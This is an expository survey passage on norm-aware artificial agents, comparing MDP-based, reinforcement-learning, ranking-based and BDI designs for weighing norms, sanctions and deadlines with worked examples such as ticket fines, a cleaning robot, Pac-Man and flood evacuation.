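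A manufacturer needs to know both the expected utility of a contract and the probability of violating it, because the two can favor different contracts. Suppose one contract pays 100 and the manufacturer would deliver late 10% of the time, while another pays 120 and it would deliver late half the time. If the penalty for lateness is 40, the contracts are worth 96 and 100 on average. The second has the higher expected utility, but the manufacturer is five times as likely to violate it. If airlines tell one another about late deliveries, the manufacturer's reputation also suffers, and the penalty of 40 understates its loss. Fagundes and colleagues left the relation between violations, utility and reputation to future work.

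The contract case also shows that an agent can violate a norm without choosing to disobey it. A manufacturer whose policy aims to comply throughout may still miss its deadline if a supplier sends a part late. The violation risk covers both the agent's choices and events outside its control.

*Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes* (Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues, 2016) compares a norm-compliant agent with a self-interested one in a simulated environment, varying the penalties and the chance of detection. The comparison measures the cost of complying with norms and shows how much harder norms make the agent's reasoning.

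The ticket example with the five-trip ban shows how such a measure behaves. The compliant rider gains 7 per trip whatever the inspectors do. The self-interested rider gains 8 at a detection probability of 2%, so the compliant rider gives up 1 per trip. The gap narrows as detection rises and is zero above 3.2%, because the self-interested rider then buys a ticket too. At 4%, an operator could not tell the two riders apart. The agents behave differently only when enforcement is weak, so a test at a single detection rate is a poor guide to which kind of agent is being tested.

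### Agents that put compliance first

A self-interested agent breaks any norm when the expected sanction is smaller than the gain from breaking it. That may be acceptable when the norm is buying a train ticket, but few people would want a household robot to risk injuring someone because the expected fine was low. Other designs combine norms with MDPs but try to minimize violations.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, give each norm a weight and write its content in linear temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "until". An automaton for each norm runs alongside the MDP and tracks whether the agent's history so far satisfies the norm. At every step the agent either keeps or suspends each norm, and each suspension adds the norm's weight to the total cost. The best policy has the lowest total cost, with later suspensions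 counting slightly less.

One example is a vacuum-cleaning robot whose norms have weights of 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people who are talking, 200 for avoiding damage to itself, and 40,000 for keeping humans from injury. When the robot finds a puddle that would damage it, it waits three steps for the water to evaporate, at a cost of 2.97, instead of vacuuming at a cost of 200. When it finds broken glass, a person has a 12.5% chance of walking into the room at each step, so ignoring the glass even once costs at least $1+40{,}000\times 0.125=5{,}001$. The robot therefore vacuums up the glass and accepts the damage.

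In a further scenario the robot can warn the person, who is probably on the phone. Interrupting the call adds 3.96 to the expected cost, and leaving the glass on the floor forever adds 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up. The figure of 100 comes from the discount factor of 0.99, since a cost of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-0.99)$. With a factor of 0.995 the figure would be 200, and the robot would do better to vacuum up the glass and damage itself. The discount factor, which the designer may have chosen for mathematical convenience, therefore determines the choice between two norms in this scenario. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable.

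These weights are used to weigh the suspension of one norm against another, not against the agent's own goals. They don't depend on detection, so suspending a norm counts the same whether or not anybody is watching. An agent built this way would buy a ticket on an empty train with no inspectors, and would travel without one only if a weightier norm required it, such as getting an injured person to hospital.

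A reinforcement learner can instead find a good policy by trial and error, from the rewards that follow its actions, without knowing the transition probabilities in advance. Neufeld's *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* adds a "normative supervisor" to such a learner. The supervisor translates the current situation and the norms into a formal logic and runs a theorem prover to check whether the norms forbid the action the learner has taken. If they do, the learner receives a penalty, which it records separately from the rewards for its task.

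One version of the learner first finds the actions with the best expected compliance and then picks the one among them that best serves its task. The size of the penalty makes no difference to this learner, because replacing a penalty of 1 with one of 100 multiplies every policy's expected penalty by 100 and leaves their order unchanged. By contrast, raising the rider's fine from 60 to 600 would lower the threshold from 5% to 0.5%. Another version multiplies the compliance score by a weight and adds it to the task score. The designer still has to choose a magnitude here, because the weight must be large enough for compliance to take priority.

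Neufeld tested the method on a small version of Pac-Man, in which the player collects food while avoiding a ghost. After eating a power pellet, the player can eat the ghost for 200 extra points. Under the norms, Pac-Man had to be benevolent, eating a scared ghost counted as eating a person, and eating a person was not benevolent. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games. Neufeld also tried using the supervisor as a filter that blocks forbidden actions during play. The two versions of the learner had identical results, so they share a row in the table.

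| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary learner with filter | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Learner trained with penalties | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Learner trained with penalties, with filter | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Training with penalties reduced ghost-eating to a sixth of its former level. The filter eliminated it but lost nearly all the points, because the ordinary learner had formed its policy without the norm and the filter intervened only at the last moment. Neufeld compares this to a car that learns a road is private only on reaching it and has to turn back, when it could have planned a different route. The combination won the most games and scored highest, and it ate only one ghost in roughly a thousand games, through an accidental collision. Its small lead in score over the ordinary learner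 probably means little, since the ghost moves at random. The environment was also tiny, a grid of five by three cells.

Pass-or-fail penalties, unlike graded sanctions, don't distinguish less serious violations from more serious ones. Suppose a passenger must buy a ticket or, failing that, report to the guard and pay on board. Someone who reports has behaved better than someone who hides in the toilet, but Neufeld's method gives both the same penalty because neither bought a ticket. Fallback duties like this are common in law, and paying a fine is one of them. In *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld (2023) then describes a version that counts violations, and also has the filter choose a "lesser evil" when every available action breaks some norm. Neufeld judges both filtering and penalty training effective but flawed, and best used together.

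### How the number of states grows

Most of these methods need much more computation as the number of norms rises. With the 2010 construction, an agent considering ten norms solves an MDP eleven times the size of the original. If several sanctions could be in force together, such as a travel ban and a suspended driving licence, the agent would need a copy for each combination, or 1,024 copies for ten norms. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's method, the numbers of states and actions also double with each added norm, and they concede that the method soon becomes intractable.

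Norms with deadlines add to the problem. In an MDP, the current state must contain everything relevant, but whether an agent has missed a deadline depends on when the time limit began. *Decision Theoretic Norm-Governed Planning* (Gasparini, Norman and colleagues, 2016) therefore adds a record of each norm's status to the state. In its test, agents patrol a restricted stretch of sea under four norms and must intercept unauthorised boats before a deadline. With two agents and two boats, the record increased the number of states from 223 to 2,128. With a third boat, it increased the number from 781 to 28,360, and generating the model took about twelve minutes instead of 18 seconds. With a third agent instead of a third boat, the increase was smaller, from 1,141 to 8,445, presumably because each boat starts its own deadline.

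The obvious remedy is to ignore norms that don't currently apply. Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues, in *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning*, criticise the 2016 model of Fagundes and colleagues for including every norm in the state space, so that adding or removing one means recalculating everything. They replace the large model with many small ones. One covers the task alone, and each of the others adds a set of norms that can apply at the same time. The robot solves them all in advance and switches between them as it moves. If no more than two of 20 norms ever apply together, it needs at most 211 small models, compared with more than a million if any combination of the norms could apply.

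In 50 random trials, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues could not compute the full model for more than 20 norms on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. Computing time for the full model grew exponentially with the number of norms. It grew much more slowly for the modular version as long as few norms interacted, but if every norm interacts with every other, the modular version is no faster.

The modular agent collected somewhat less reward than the full model, apparently because it doesn't account for norms before they apply. In one traffic example, a car leaves one highway for another without knowing that the direction rule there forbids its route, and then has to loop back. Two small models can even send a robot back and forth between the same two states. When the robot detects such repetition, it switches to a model that includes both sets of norms. As in the private-road problem, an agent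 that saves computation by leaving out norms that do not apply yet lacks the norms it needs to plan ahead.

### Probabilities that the agent has to guess

*Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information* (Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes, 2014) points out that much work on norm-aware agents assumes the enforcer notices every violation, which removes the need to estimate a detection probability. Under that assumption, the rider compares the fare of 3 with the fine of 60 and always buys a ticket.

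Meneguzzi and colleagues studied agents that misjudge the probability of detection. Their Parking World is a grid of 25 cells with a no-parking cell in the middle. An agent that stops there gains 0.5 if nobody notices and loses 1 if the enforcer does. Eleven agents each learned the best policy for a different detection probability, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points, and then moved to a world where the probability was 50%. The agents that had assumed too little enforcement received less than they expected, because they were sanctioned more often. Those that had assumed too much received what they expected, so they had no evidence that their estimate was wrong.

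Meneguzzi and colleagues add that these cautious agents could have gained more reward by exploiting the weaker enforcement. With the rewards they used, this isn't true at a 50% detection probability, where stopping in the forbidden cell brings an average loss of 0.25. Stopping there brings a net gain only if the detection probability is below about a third. The argument about missing feedback still holds, and it applies fully when the true probability is below that threshold. An enforcer could even exploit the missing feedback by being strict with newcomers and relaxing later.

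Overestimating the chance of being caught is a more serious problem for an agent that can't observe enforcement while it complies. A driver who never parks illegally may learn nothing about traffic wardens, but a train passenger meets inspectors with or without a ticket, so an overcautious passenger can count them and correct the estimate without risking a penalty.

Even with good feedback, small probabilities take a long time to learn. A rider who makes 20 trips without meeting an inspector may feel safe, but this happens about 67% of the time if the probability of inspection on each trip is 2%, and about 19% of the time if it is 8%. The result is only about three and a half times as likely at the lower probability. If the true probability is 8%, a rider who travels without a ticket to gather this evidence loses an average of 1.80 per trip.

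### Violations without a price

Using expected cost also assumes that all losses can be measured on one scale and that only the average matters. A 5% risk of a fine of 60 has the same expected cost as a ticket for 3, but the two are not equivalent for a traveller who has only 40 in the bank and needs it for rent. A designer can account for this by including the traveller's savings in the state and assigning a low value to being unable to pay, though this requires more states.

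Some violations cannot be given a numerical cost. Gasparini and colleagues consider an organisation that punishes disclosing a top-secret document ten times as heavily as disclosing a secret one. An agent that adds up penalties would conclude that leaking ten secret documents is exactly as bad as leaking one top-secret document. The organisation may never have meant that, since the penalties were supposed to show only which violations are more serious.

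Their alternative sorts violations into levels of severity, so that one violation at a higher level outweighs any number at a lower level. To use this in planning, they give each level a cost that is infinitely small compared with the level above. They also concentrate the search on states likely to lead to severe violations. With two agents and three boats, this cut the average planning time for an initial policy from 1,415 seconds to 1,041, with no significant difference in the quality of the result.

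Strict levels also have an awkward consequence when outcomes are uncertain. If no number of secret documents can equal one top-secret document, an agent would disclose a thousand secret documents to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of leaking the top-secret one. Few security officers would agree with that choice, and the natural way to explain why is to say roughly how many secret documents the risk is worth, which again measures both levels on a common scale.

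## Ranking goals against sanctions under deadlines

An agent can choose between obeying and violating a norm without detection probabilities or numerical values for outcomes, provided it knows which outcomes matter more to it. Someone whose child falls ill on the day a review is due can decide what to do without estimating the consequences of a late review. Researchers have built such rankings into agents in two ways. BOID ranks categories of motive, such as obligations and desires. The later language N-2APL ranks individual goals and sanctions, and also checks what the agent has time to do.

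### Social and selfish agents in BOID

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) presents a design for an agent with more desires and obligations than it can follow. Its four components contain conditional rules for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. The agent applies these rules one at a time, and no rule can add a conclusion that contradicts an earlier one, so when two components conflict, the one whose rules are applied first takes priority.

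An agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can be ranked in 24 orders. Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that start with beliefs, because an agent that put its desires first would be prone to wishful thinking. It might want a long holiday, believe that it can't get time off work, and conclude that it is going anyway. They call an agent "social" if it puts its obligations before its desires and "selfish" if it does the reverse. An agent of either type is "simple-minded", or stable, if it puts its existing intentions before both obligations and desires.

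In one example, an agent intends to go to a conference, and a secretary has already booked an expensive flight. The agent wants a good hotel but has an obligation not to spend too much on the trip. A stable social agent applies the obligation first and concludes that, after such a flight, it can afford only a cheap hotel. Its desire for a better one contradicts that conclusion and therefore has no effect. A stable selfish agent applies the desire first and stays in the better hotel.

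After each new conclusion, the agent returns to its beliefs to see what else follows. This matters when breaking one obligation triggers another. In an example Broersen and colleagues take from Dignum and others, Al has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris. If Al doesn't intend to do Bob's task, he must tell Bob. The task may be trivial, but failing to tell Bob could make Al look unreliable. If Al compared only the two tasks, he would miss this. The full version of BOID therefore works out several complete sets of consequences before choosing one, but Broersen and colleagues leave open how it should choose.

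BOID is a crude tool for weighing sanctions because it ranks entire components, such as obligations over desires. A social passenger buys a ticket whether the fine is 6 or 600, and a selfish one who would rather keep the money rides without a ticket either way. BOID's rules contain no sanctions, and Broersen and colleagues left scheduling to later work.

### Obligations as goals and prohibitions as checks

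N-2APL, a language that Alechina and colleagues designed for norm-aware agents, ranks goals and sanctions on a single scale. A reviewer could rank a family emergency above being blacklisted by a major conference, and a personal project below that but above being blacklisted by a workshop. Two special cases are social agents, which rank all obligations above all their own goals, and selfish agents, which rank them all below.

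When the organisation sends the agent an obligation, the agent adopts it as a goal with a deadline. The goal's priority is the importance of avoiding the sanction. Alechina and colleagues specify that the agent places no value on fulfilling the obligation for its own sake, so a reviewer who doesn't mind being blacklisted for failing to review a paper gives the review a low priority.

A prohibition gives the agent nothing to achieve, so it doesn't become a goal. The agent stores the prohibition and checks its plans against it. Each action that changes the environment has a list of effects, and a plan violates a prohibition if the forbidden state is among the effects of its actions. The agent drops the plan if avoiding the sanction has a higher priority than the plan's goal. Otherwise, it can carry out the plan and accept the sanction.

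In *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues describe the first implementation of N-2APL, which they used for a game called GeoSense. Pursuers search a map for a truck carrying radioactive waste, and in this version software agents play all the parts. The truck's goals are to reach a certain position within two minutes and to drop some of its load within one minute. It loses 500 points if it enters a forbidden area. The program ranks reaching the position first, avoiding this loss second and dropping the load third. The truck will therefore enter the forbidden area if necessary to reach the position, but not to drop its load.

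This check works only if the programmer has listed every relevant effect. If the list for a "move" action contained only the destination, the truck could drive through a forbidden area on the way and the check would not detect the violation.

### Which plans fit together

The agent must also determine which plans it can complete in time. The programmer gives each plan a duration and may mark it as atomic, meaning it cannot overlap with another atomic plan. Reviewing a paper is atomic because it takes a reviewer's full attention, so the reviewer must finish one review before starting another. Eating a sandwich and taking a train are not atomic, so the reviewer can do both while reviewing a paper.

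A set of plans is feasible if it meets three conditions:

1. Every plan can finish by its deadline. If $ne(\pi)$ is the time at which plan $\pi$ will next run, $et(\pi)$ its total duration, $ex(\pi)$ the time already spent on it and $dl(\pi)$ its deadline, then

$$ne(\pi)+et(\pi)-ex(\pi)\le dl(\pi).$$

2. No two atomic plans run at the same time.
3. If an atomic plan is already running, the other atomic plans wait until it finishes.

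Under the third condition, the agent can abandon a running plan for something more important, but it can't pause one atomic plan to run another.

Many sets of plans may be feasible, including the empty set, so the agent also needs a rule about what it may leave out. Alechina and colleagues require a "preference-maximal" set, meaning that the agent may omit a plan only if the plan cannot meet its deadline even on its own, clashes with chosen plans of equal or higher priority, or violates a prohibition of equal or higher priority.

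### The scheduling procedure

The agent reschedules whenever it considers a new plan for one of its goals. It puts the new plan together with those it has already adopted and proceeds as follows:

1. It sorts all the plans from highest to lowest priority and considers them in that order.
2. It compares each plan's effects with the prohibitions, and drops the plan if it violates one with a higher priority.
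3. If the plan is not atomic, the agent checks whether it could finish on time by starting now. If so, it runs the plan alongside the others.
4. If the plan is atomic, the agent tentatively inserts it among the atomic plans it has already accepted, in order of deadline. It keeps the plan if all of them would still finish on time. Otherwise it drops the plan and restores the previous schedule.

Step 4 only needs to order the tasks by deadline. By a standard result in scheduling, if any order lets a set of such tasks finish on time, doing the one with the earliest deadline first does too.

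Suppose a reviewer has a family emergency and two reviews to write, none of which can overlap.

| Priority | Task | Hours needed | Due at hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Family emergency | 3 | 4 | Hours 0 to 3 |
| Middle | Review 2 | 2 | 6 | Hours 3 to 5 |
| Lowest | Review 1 | 2 | 5 | Dropped |

The agent accepts the emergency first, since it can finish that task an hour before its deadline. Review 2 can follow and finish at hour 5. Review 1 is due before review 2, so the agent tries it in between, from hour 3 to hour 5. Review 1 would be on time, but review 2 would then finish at hour 7, an hour late. The three tasks need seven hours and the last deadline is at hour 6, so the agent drops review 1 and accepts the sanction for it.

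The agent uses priority to decide which tasks to accept and deadlines to decide their order. An agent that worked through all three tasks in deadline order would finish review 1 but miss review 2, which matters more. If the emergency took only two hours, the agent would have time for all three tasks and would write review 1 before review 2, even though review 1 has lower priority.

The agent can also abandon a plan it has already started. If the emergency arose half an hour into review 1, finishing that review would take another hour and a half. The agent would then finish dealing with the emergency four and a half hours after it arose, half an hour late, so it would abandon the review.

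### What the procedure guarantees

Alechina and colleagues call an agent "norm-aware rational" if it commits to a preference-maximal set of plans. They prove that an N-2APL agent always does so, and that its scheduling time grows only with the square of the number of plans. It follows that a social agent fulfils all its obligations if it has compatible plans for them. In the worst case, a selfish agent incurs every sanction in the system.

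Preference-maximality is a weaker standard of rationality than choosing the best possible set of tasks. Suppose three tasks have equal priority and are all due at hour 4. One takes four hours and the others take two hours each. An agent that considers the long task first accepts it and drops both short ones. Its choice is preference-maximal, but it could have completed two tasks instead of one. When all priorities are equal, the agent can avoid this by using the Moore-Hodgson algorithm, which quickly finds a schedule with the fewest late tasks (*Lawler-Moore Speedups via Additive Combinatorics*, 2026).

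Alechina and colleagues also define a "perfectly" norm-aware rational agent, which always finds the best set, and prove that its deliberation is intractable. The reason is easiest to see when priorities are numbers that can be added. Suppose a task worth 10 takes four hours, two others worth 6 each take three hours each, and all are due at hour 6. The agent should give up the most valuable task, because the two smaller ones are worth 12 together. Under a strict ranking, no number of lower-priority tasks can outweigh a higher one, so the agent can settle each plan in turn without reconsidering it. Once small sanctions can add up to outweigh a large one, a later combination of plans may overturn any earlier decision. With 30 tasks there are more than a billion combinations.

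When all the deadlines are the same, this is the knapsack problem, the problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit. It is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time.

However, knapsack is one of the easier NP-complete problems. *Minimizing the Weighted Number of Tardy Jobs via (max,+)-Convolutions* (2022) describes the corresponding scheduling problem with different deadlines as only "weakly" NP-hard. An algorithm that Lawler and Moore published in the late 1960s solves it exactly, in time that depends on the number of tasks and the size of the numbers involved. It takes the tasks in order of deadline and records the best total value for each possible amount of time spent. For 30 tasks measured in whole hours over a 40-hour week, this takes a table of about 1,200 entries.

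The size of the table depends on the unit of time. The GeoSense implementation measures deadlines in milliseconds, which would produce more than four billion entries. Rounding to minutes would leave 72,000, which a computer can handle easily. The intractability proof, though correct, is therefore a weak reason for an agent with a few dozen tasks to ignore the sum of its sanctions.

Other restrictions in N-2APL have a stronger justification. Its prohibitions never expire. If a ban on phone calls ended at five o'clock, the agent could wait and call then, so the scheduler would have to handle earliest starting times as well as deadlines. That problem is strongly NP-complete, meaning that it stays hard even when all the numbers are small, so a table like Lawler and Moore's doesn't help. Alechina and colleagues use the same result to explain why a plan must be atomic either as a whole or not at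 all. If a plan began with a train journey and then required undivided attention, the second part couldn't start until the first had finished, which again creates an earliest starting time.

### The price of a strict ranking

Strict ranking leads to extreme choices when many small losses are at stake. Suppose a review for a major conference takes six hours, six workshop reviews take an hour each, and all are due in six hours. If the agent ranks being blacklisted by the conference as even slightly worse than being blacklisted by a workshop, it writes the conference review, misses the other six, and goes on six blacklists. In GeoSense, the truck starts with 1,000 points. If its route crossed three forbidden cells at 500 points each, the penalties would total 1,500 points, more than it had. It would still drive on, because the position ranks higher than any number of such penalties.

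Alechina and colleagues justify the ranking partly by the lack of a common measure for sanctions. But an agent that doesn't know how the losses compare has no grounds for a strict ranking, under which one conference review outweighs any number of workshop reviews.

Winikoff and colleagues set looser requirements for the ranking. Their agent's preferences must not be circular, but the agent can leave two options unranked. It may then pick any option unless it prefers another one. This suits the undecided reviewer better. However, their method chooses between plans for one goal at a time and doesn't work out which of many tasks the agent has time to finish before their deadlines.

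A ranking also leaves out how likely a sanction is. N-2APL assumes that the organisation monitors its agents and punishes violations, so a severe sanction has a high priority even if the enforcer hardly ever imposes it. A passenger agent that ranks avoiding the fine above saving the fare always buys a ticket, and one with the opposite ranking never does. Neither would change its behaviour if the operator inspected tickets four times as often, unless somebody changed the ranking.

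The programmer supplies the ranking, usually without explaining it. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID*, criticize the original BOID for this. In their example, an agent has promised to meet a friend for lunch and comes across a drowning child on the way. A programmer can make the agent help the child by giving that obligation a higher priority, but nothing in the agent represents the reason, which is that saving a life matters more than keeping a promise. They propose rules that link each obligation to its purpose. The same criticism applies to N-2APL, in which a sanction's priority is just a position in a list.

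A ranking may be better than numerical values when those values would be guesswork. Most people would find it easier to say that a family emergency comes before a review than to give each a value, and small errors in those values don't change the order. A strict ranking is most reasonable when the levels are far apart in importance and few low-priority tasks compete with each important one.

### Plans that take longer than expected

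Alechina and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that the agent knows in advance exactly how long each plan will take, and N-2APL's guarantees depend on this assumption. In the reviewing example, the agent drops review 1 at the start to finish review 2. If review 2 then takes three and a half hours instead of two, the agent misses that deadline as well and incurs both sanctions. It would have done better to write review 1.

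Overestimating a task's duration does less damage. If the emergency ends after two hours, there is time for both reviews. The obligation to write review 1 is still among the agent's goals, so the agent can propose the plan again and find that it now fits. A cautious programmer might therefore choose generous durations, but the agent would then refuse some tasks it could have finished, and might discover the spare time too late to use it.

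Hard deadlines make errors in these estimates more serious, because the agent drops any plan it expects to finish late. Dropping a late plan makes sense for a review if the blacklist is all that matters, but not for a family emergency, where the agent would stop helping a relative if it expected to finish ten minutes after the deadline.

Later designs focus more on execution. The agent in *Real-Time BDI Agents* (2022) tracks each running plan's progress. If a plan fails its checks, the agent aborts it and passes on the information so it can deal with the problem. The agent could then start replanning before the next deadline passed, though this wouldn't recover the hours already lost.

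### Obeying norms the programmer did not foresee

An N-2APL agent can act on an obligation only if its programmer has written a plan for the goal that the obligation creates. *N-Jason* (Lee, Padget and colleagues, 2014) addresses the case in which an agent receives a norm that its program doesn't mention. It extends Jason, a widely used BDI language, by adding deadlines and priorities to events, and durations to plans.

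When an obligation arrives, an N-Jason agent first looks for a plan written for that obligation. If it finds none, it extracts the required action and looks for any plan that achieves it. It then selects a plan that is usable in the current situation and schedules it by priority and deadline, much as N-2APL does. If a plan and a prohibition it violates have equal priority, N-Jason drops the plan, whereas N-2APL keeps it.

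The main example is a robot that serves beer in a pub. Its program contains a plan for moving to a given position but nothing about fires. When a fire alarm goes off, an institution sends all participants an obligation to be at the exit by a certain time. The robot recognises that its ordinary movement plan will get it there. Because the obligation has a high priority and an early deadline, the robot goes to the exit before making its next delivery.

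The agent keeps an obligation separate from any similar goal of its own. For example, it may already intend to reach a position by time 1000, with priority 5, when it receives an obligation to be there by time 1030, with priority 10. It then has two intentions that use the same plan, each with its own deadline and priority, so it can weigh the norm against its other goals without changing its original intention.

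In these examples, each obligation comes with a priority that reflects how serious a violation would be. This helps when the programmer didn't foresee a norm and so couldn't rank its sanction in advance. But it also lets the institution make a judgement that N-2APL leaves to the agent. An institution that assigned priority 100 to every norm could override all of the robot's own goals, even with a minor norm about where to leave empty glasses.

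N-Jason can do less at once than N-2APL. Jason runs plans in a single thread, so a train journey and a review that could overlap in N-2APL have to share the agent's time. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that building the compliance strategy into the language leaves programmers less freedom to design their own. However, it means that older agents with no rules about norms can start responding to norms without being rewritten. Lee and colleagues had built a prototype but not yet evaluated its performance.

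The method also depends on the norm and the agent's plans using the same vocabulary. The pub robot can act on an obligation to be at a particular position because its movement plan is described in terms of positions. If the institution had told it to "evacuate", it would have found no matching plan and stayed where it was, even though it could drive to the exit.

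## Adapting plans to comply with a norm or break it

N-2APL and N-Jason accept or drop each plan as a whole. Often the agent could change just part of the plan, for example by buying a ticket before boarding or by driving around a forbidden area. To do this, it has to compare the norms with the plan's individual steps.

### Removing whole plans

The interpreter that Meneguzzi and Luck published in 2009 edits the agent's plan library, adding plans to fulfil obligations and suppressing those that would violate prohibitions. These changes last only while the norm is in force.

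The agent can ignore a norm when it first learns of it, but after accepting the norm it cannot decide to break it on a particular occasion. Neto, da Silva and de Lucena also object in *NBDI* that the interpreter disregards priorities, so it may suppress the plan for an important goal because of a minor prohibition.

In *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues criticise the 2009 system as too coarse because its norms can refer only to one specific instance of a plan or to all instances of it. To forbid a rescue team from moving people into unsafe areas, for example, the programmer must either write a separate prohibition for each unsafe area or let the interpreter suppress the whole evacuation plan.

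### Restricting how the agent carries out a plan

A norm can instead restrict the details of an action. *Acting on Norm Constrained Plans*, by Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that has to set up a refugee camp. It must gather information about a site, have the site cleared, and build the camp and its roads. It can clear the site itself or have another organisation do so. In their notation, an obligation on clearing the site might require the work to take place at certain map coordinates. The obligation applies only if the agent does the work itself, so an agent that finds the coordinates inconvenient can hand the job to the other organisation without violating the norm.

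The agent searches for the combination of norms to obey and violate that gives it the highest utility. The search can be large because each action may bring further norms into force. At each step, the algorithm considers every combination of the rules that might apply, so ten rules produce 1,024 combinations.

Several of the same researchers developed the idea into an architecture called ν-BDI, in which the Greek letter stands for norms and is a pun on "new". In the main example, software assistants help an emergency team respond to a flood in a region with five areas. Area 1 is high-risk, meaning that it contains buildings such as hospitals or prisons, and the flooding there reaches a medium level. The plan for this situation has three steps:

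1. Isolate area 1 so that nobody can enter.
2. Evacuate everyone in area 1 to another area.
3. Send emergency crews to area 1 from a third area.

The second and third steps must use areas that are not high-risk, and the evacuees' area must have a lower number than the crews' area. This leaves six versions of the plan. One norm forbids evacuating people into an unsafe area. Another obliges the team to send crews from nearby, which here means area 2, 3 or 4.

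The agent simulates each version of the plan using a list of what every action changes, and records which norms come into force, which expire, and which the plan fulfils or violates. No area counts as unsafe at the start, but the agent's first step, isolating area 1, makes area 2 unsafe and brings the prohibition into force. An agent that checked the plan only against the norms in force at the start would miss the prohibition.

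An earlier version of the architecture had that weakness. In *Nu-BDI*, Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues attach the conditions of each current norm to the plan steps it affects. An obligation to use areas 2 to 4 restricts the possible values to those areas, and a prohibition on area 3 removes that value. The agent can then reject unsuitable values before it starts. However, the published rule for prohibitions negates each condition separately, which doesn't work for a range. For a ban on areas 3 to 5, the rule negates "at least 3" and "at most 5" to give "below 3 and above 5", which no area satisfies.

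The later version scores each way of carrying out the plan with the formula

$$\text{utility}(p)=\text{base}(p)+w_f f-w_v v,$$

where $\text{base}(p)$ is the value of achieving the goal with plan $p$, $f$ is the number of norms the plan fulfils, $v$ is the number it violates, and $w_f$ and $w_v$ are weights. In the flood example, the base value is 0 and both weights are 1.

| Evacuees go to | Crews come from | Ban on unsafe areas | Duty to use nearby crews | Score |
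|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

The agent therefore evacuates people to area 3 and sends crews from area 4. The 2009 interpreter would have needed either a general ban on evacuation or a list of separate bans, and the general ban would have ruled out this option and the other five.

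The formula is less convincing when no version complies with both norms. Suppose area 4 also becomes high-risk. The two best remaining versions both score 0. One moves people into the unsafe area 2, and the other sends crews from area 5, one area too far away. Most emergency planners would accept a longer drive for the crews, but the formula gives both violations the same weight. Meneguzzi and colleagues used the same weights for all norms for simplicity, but a designer could give each norm its own.

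They describe the method as a way to violate norms selectively and incrementally when the agent could not otherwise achieve its goal. But their algorithm just scores all the versions and picks the highest-scoring one, so the agent may break a norm that it could have obeyed. With the weights above, a plan that fulfils three norms and violates one scores 2, while a plan that fulfils one and violates none scores 1. A designer who wants violation to be a last resort could give no credit for fulfilling norms and make the penalty for each violation larger than any difference in base value. The agent would then choose the plan with the fewest violations.

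The evidence for ν-BDI is thin. The paper promises an empirical evaluation but contains no measurements, only the worked flood scenario, some proofs, and a statement that testing and analysis showed the amount of computation to be reasonable. It leaves a detailed complexity analysis for later, and the amount of computation could matter in a larger region. Four possible areas give six versions of the plan, but 40 would give 780. The simulation also assumes that every action succeeds, so the agent doesn't consider what happens if the crews find the road blocked.

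### Judging a norm by the agent's goals

In ν-BDI, the designer sets the weight of a violation. Neto and colleagues instead calculate it from how the norm, its rewards and its punishments affect the agent's own goals. Their example is the leader of a rescue team who wants to evacuate aid workers in bad weather. One norm obliges the leader to evacuate them, another forbids evacuating them in bad weather, and a third forbids using helicopters in bad weather. The commander offers extra troops or helicopters for obeying the first and third norms, and takes some back for violating any of the three. Each effect on the leader's goals counts as one point.

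| Norm | Score for obeying | Score for violating |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate the aid workers | +3 | −1 |
| Do not evacuate in bad weather | −1 | −2 |
| Do not use helicopters in bad weather | +1 | −1 |

Each of the three norms is worth obeying on its own, but the first two conflict. Evacuating the workers scores $3-2=1$, and leaving them scores $-1-1=-2$, so the leader evacuates them and accepts the punishment. Since it still intends to obey the helicopter norm, it lowers the priority of every plan that uses helicopters and chooses a plan that doesn't.

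This agent knowingly violates one norm and changes its plan because of another. The scores in the example do not quite follow the published algorithm, which ignores a duty that the commander imposes as a punishment unless the duty matches one of the agent's goals. Under the algorithm, handing back troops would therefore not affect the score, but the example counts it as a loss.

### Turning a norm into a tree

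Neither ν-BDI nor NBDI can insert an extra step into a plan, and both require changes to the agent platform. Winikoff and colleagues' 2026 method is meant to work on existing platforms and to let an agent add a step, such as buying a ticket. It uses goal-plan trees, in which each goal branches into alternative plans for achieving it, and each plan branches into its actions and subgoals.

The programmer turns each norm into a small, separate tree. If the norm requires an action, the tree has three branches. The agent can violate the norm by doing nothing, conform by performing the action, or do nothing because the norm doesn't apply to it. Most of the tree's content comes from the norm's five ADICO parts. In the ticket norm, "must" means the tree has these three branches, "passenger" becomes the condition for the first two, and the fine becomes a consequence of the violating branch.

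Each option also has "valuings", which are properties that count for or against it, such as being fast, being expensive or damaging the agent's reputation. They can be rough labels, so the programmer doesn't have to combine them into a single utility. The demonstration uses numbers for costs, but these show only how large the costs are relative to each other.

| Goal | Plan | Available if | Valuings |
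|---|---|---|---|
| Go to work | Walk | the distance is short | slow, sustainable, cost 0 |
| Go to work | Share a ride | always | fast, cost 3 |
| Go to work | Drive | the agent has a car | fast, cost 2 |
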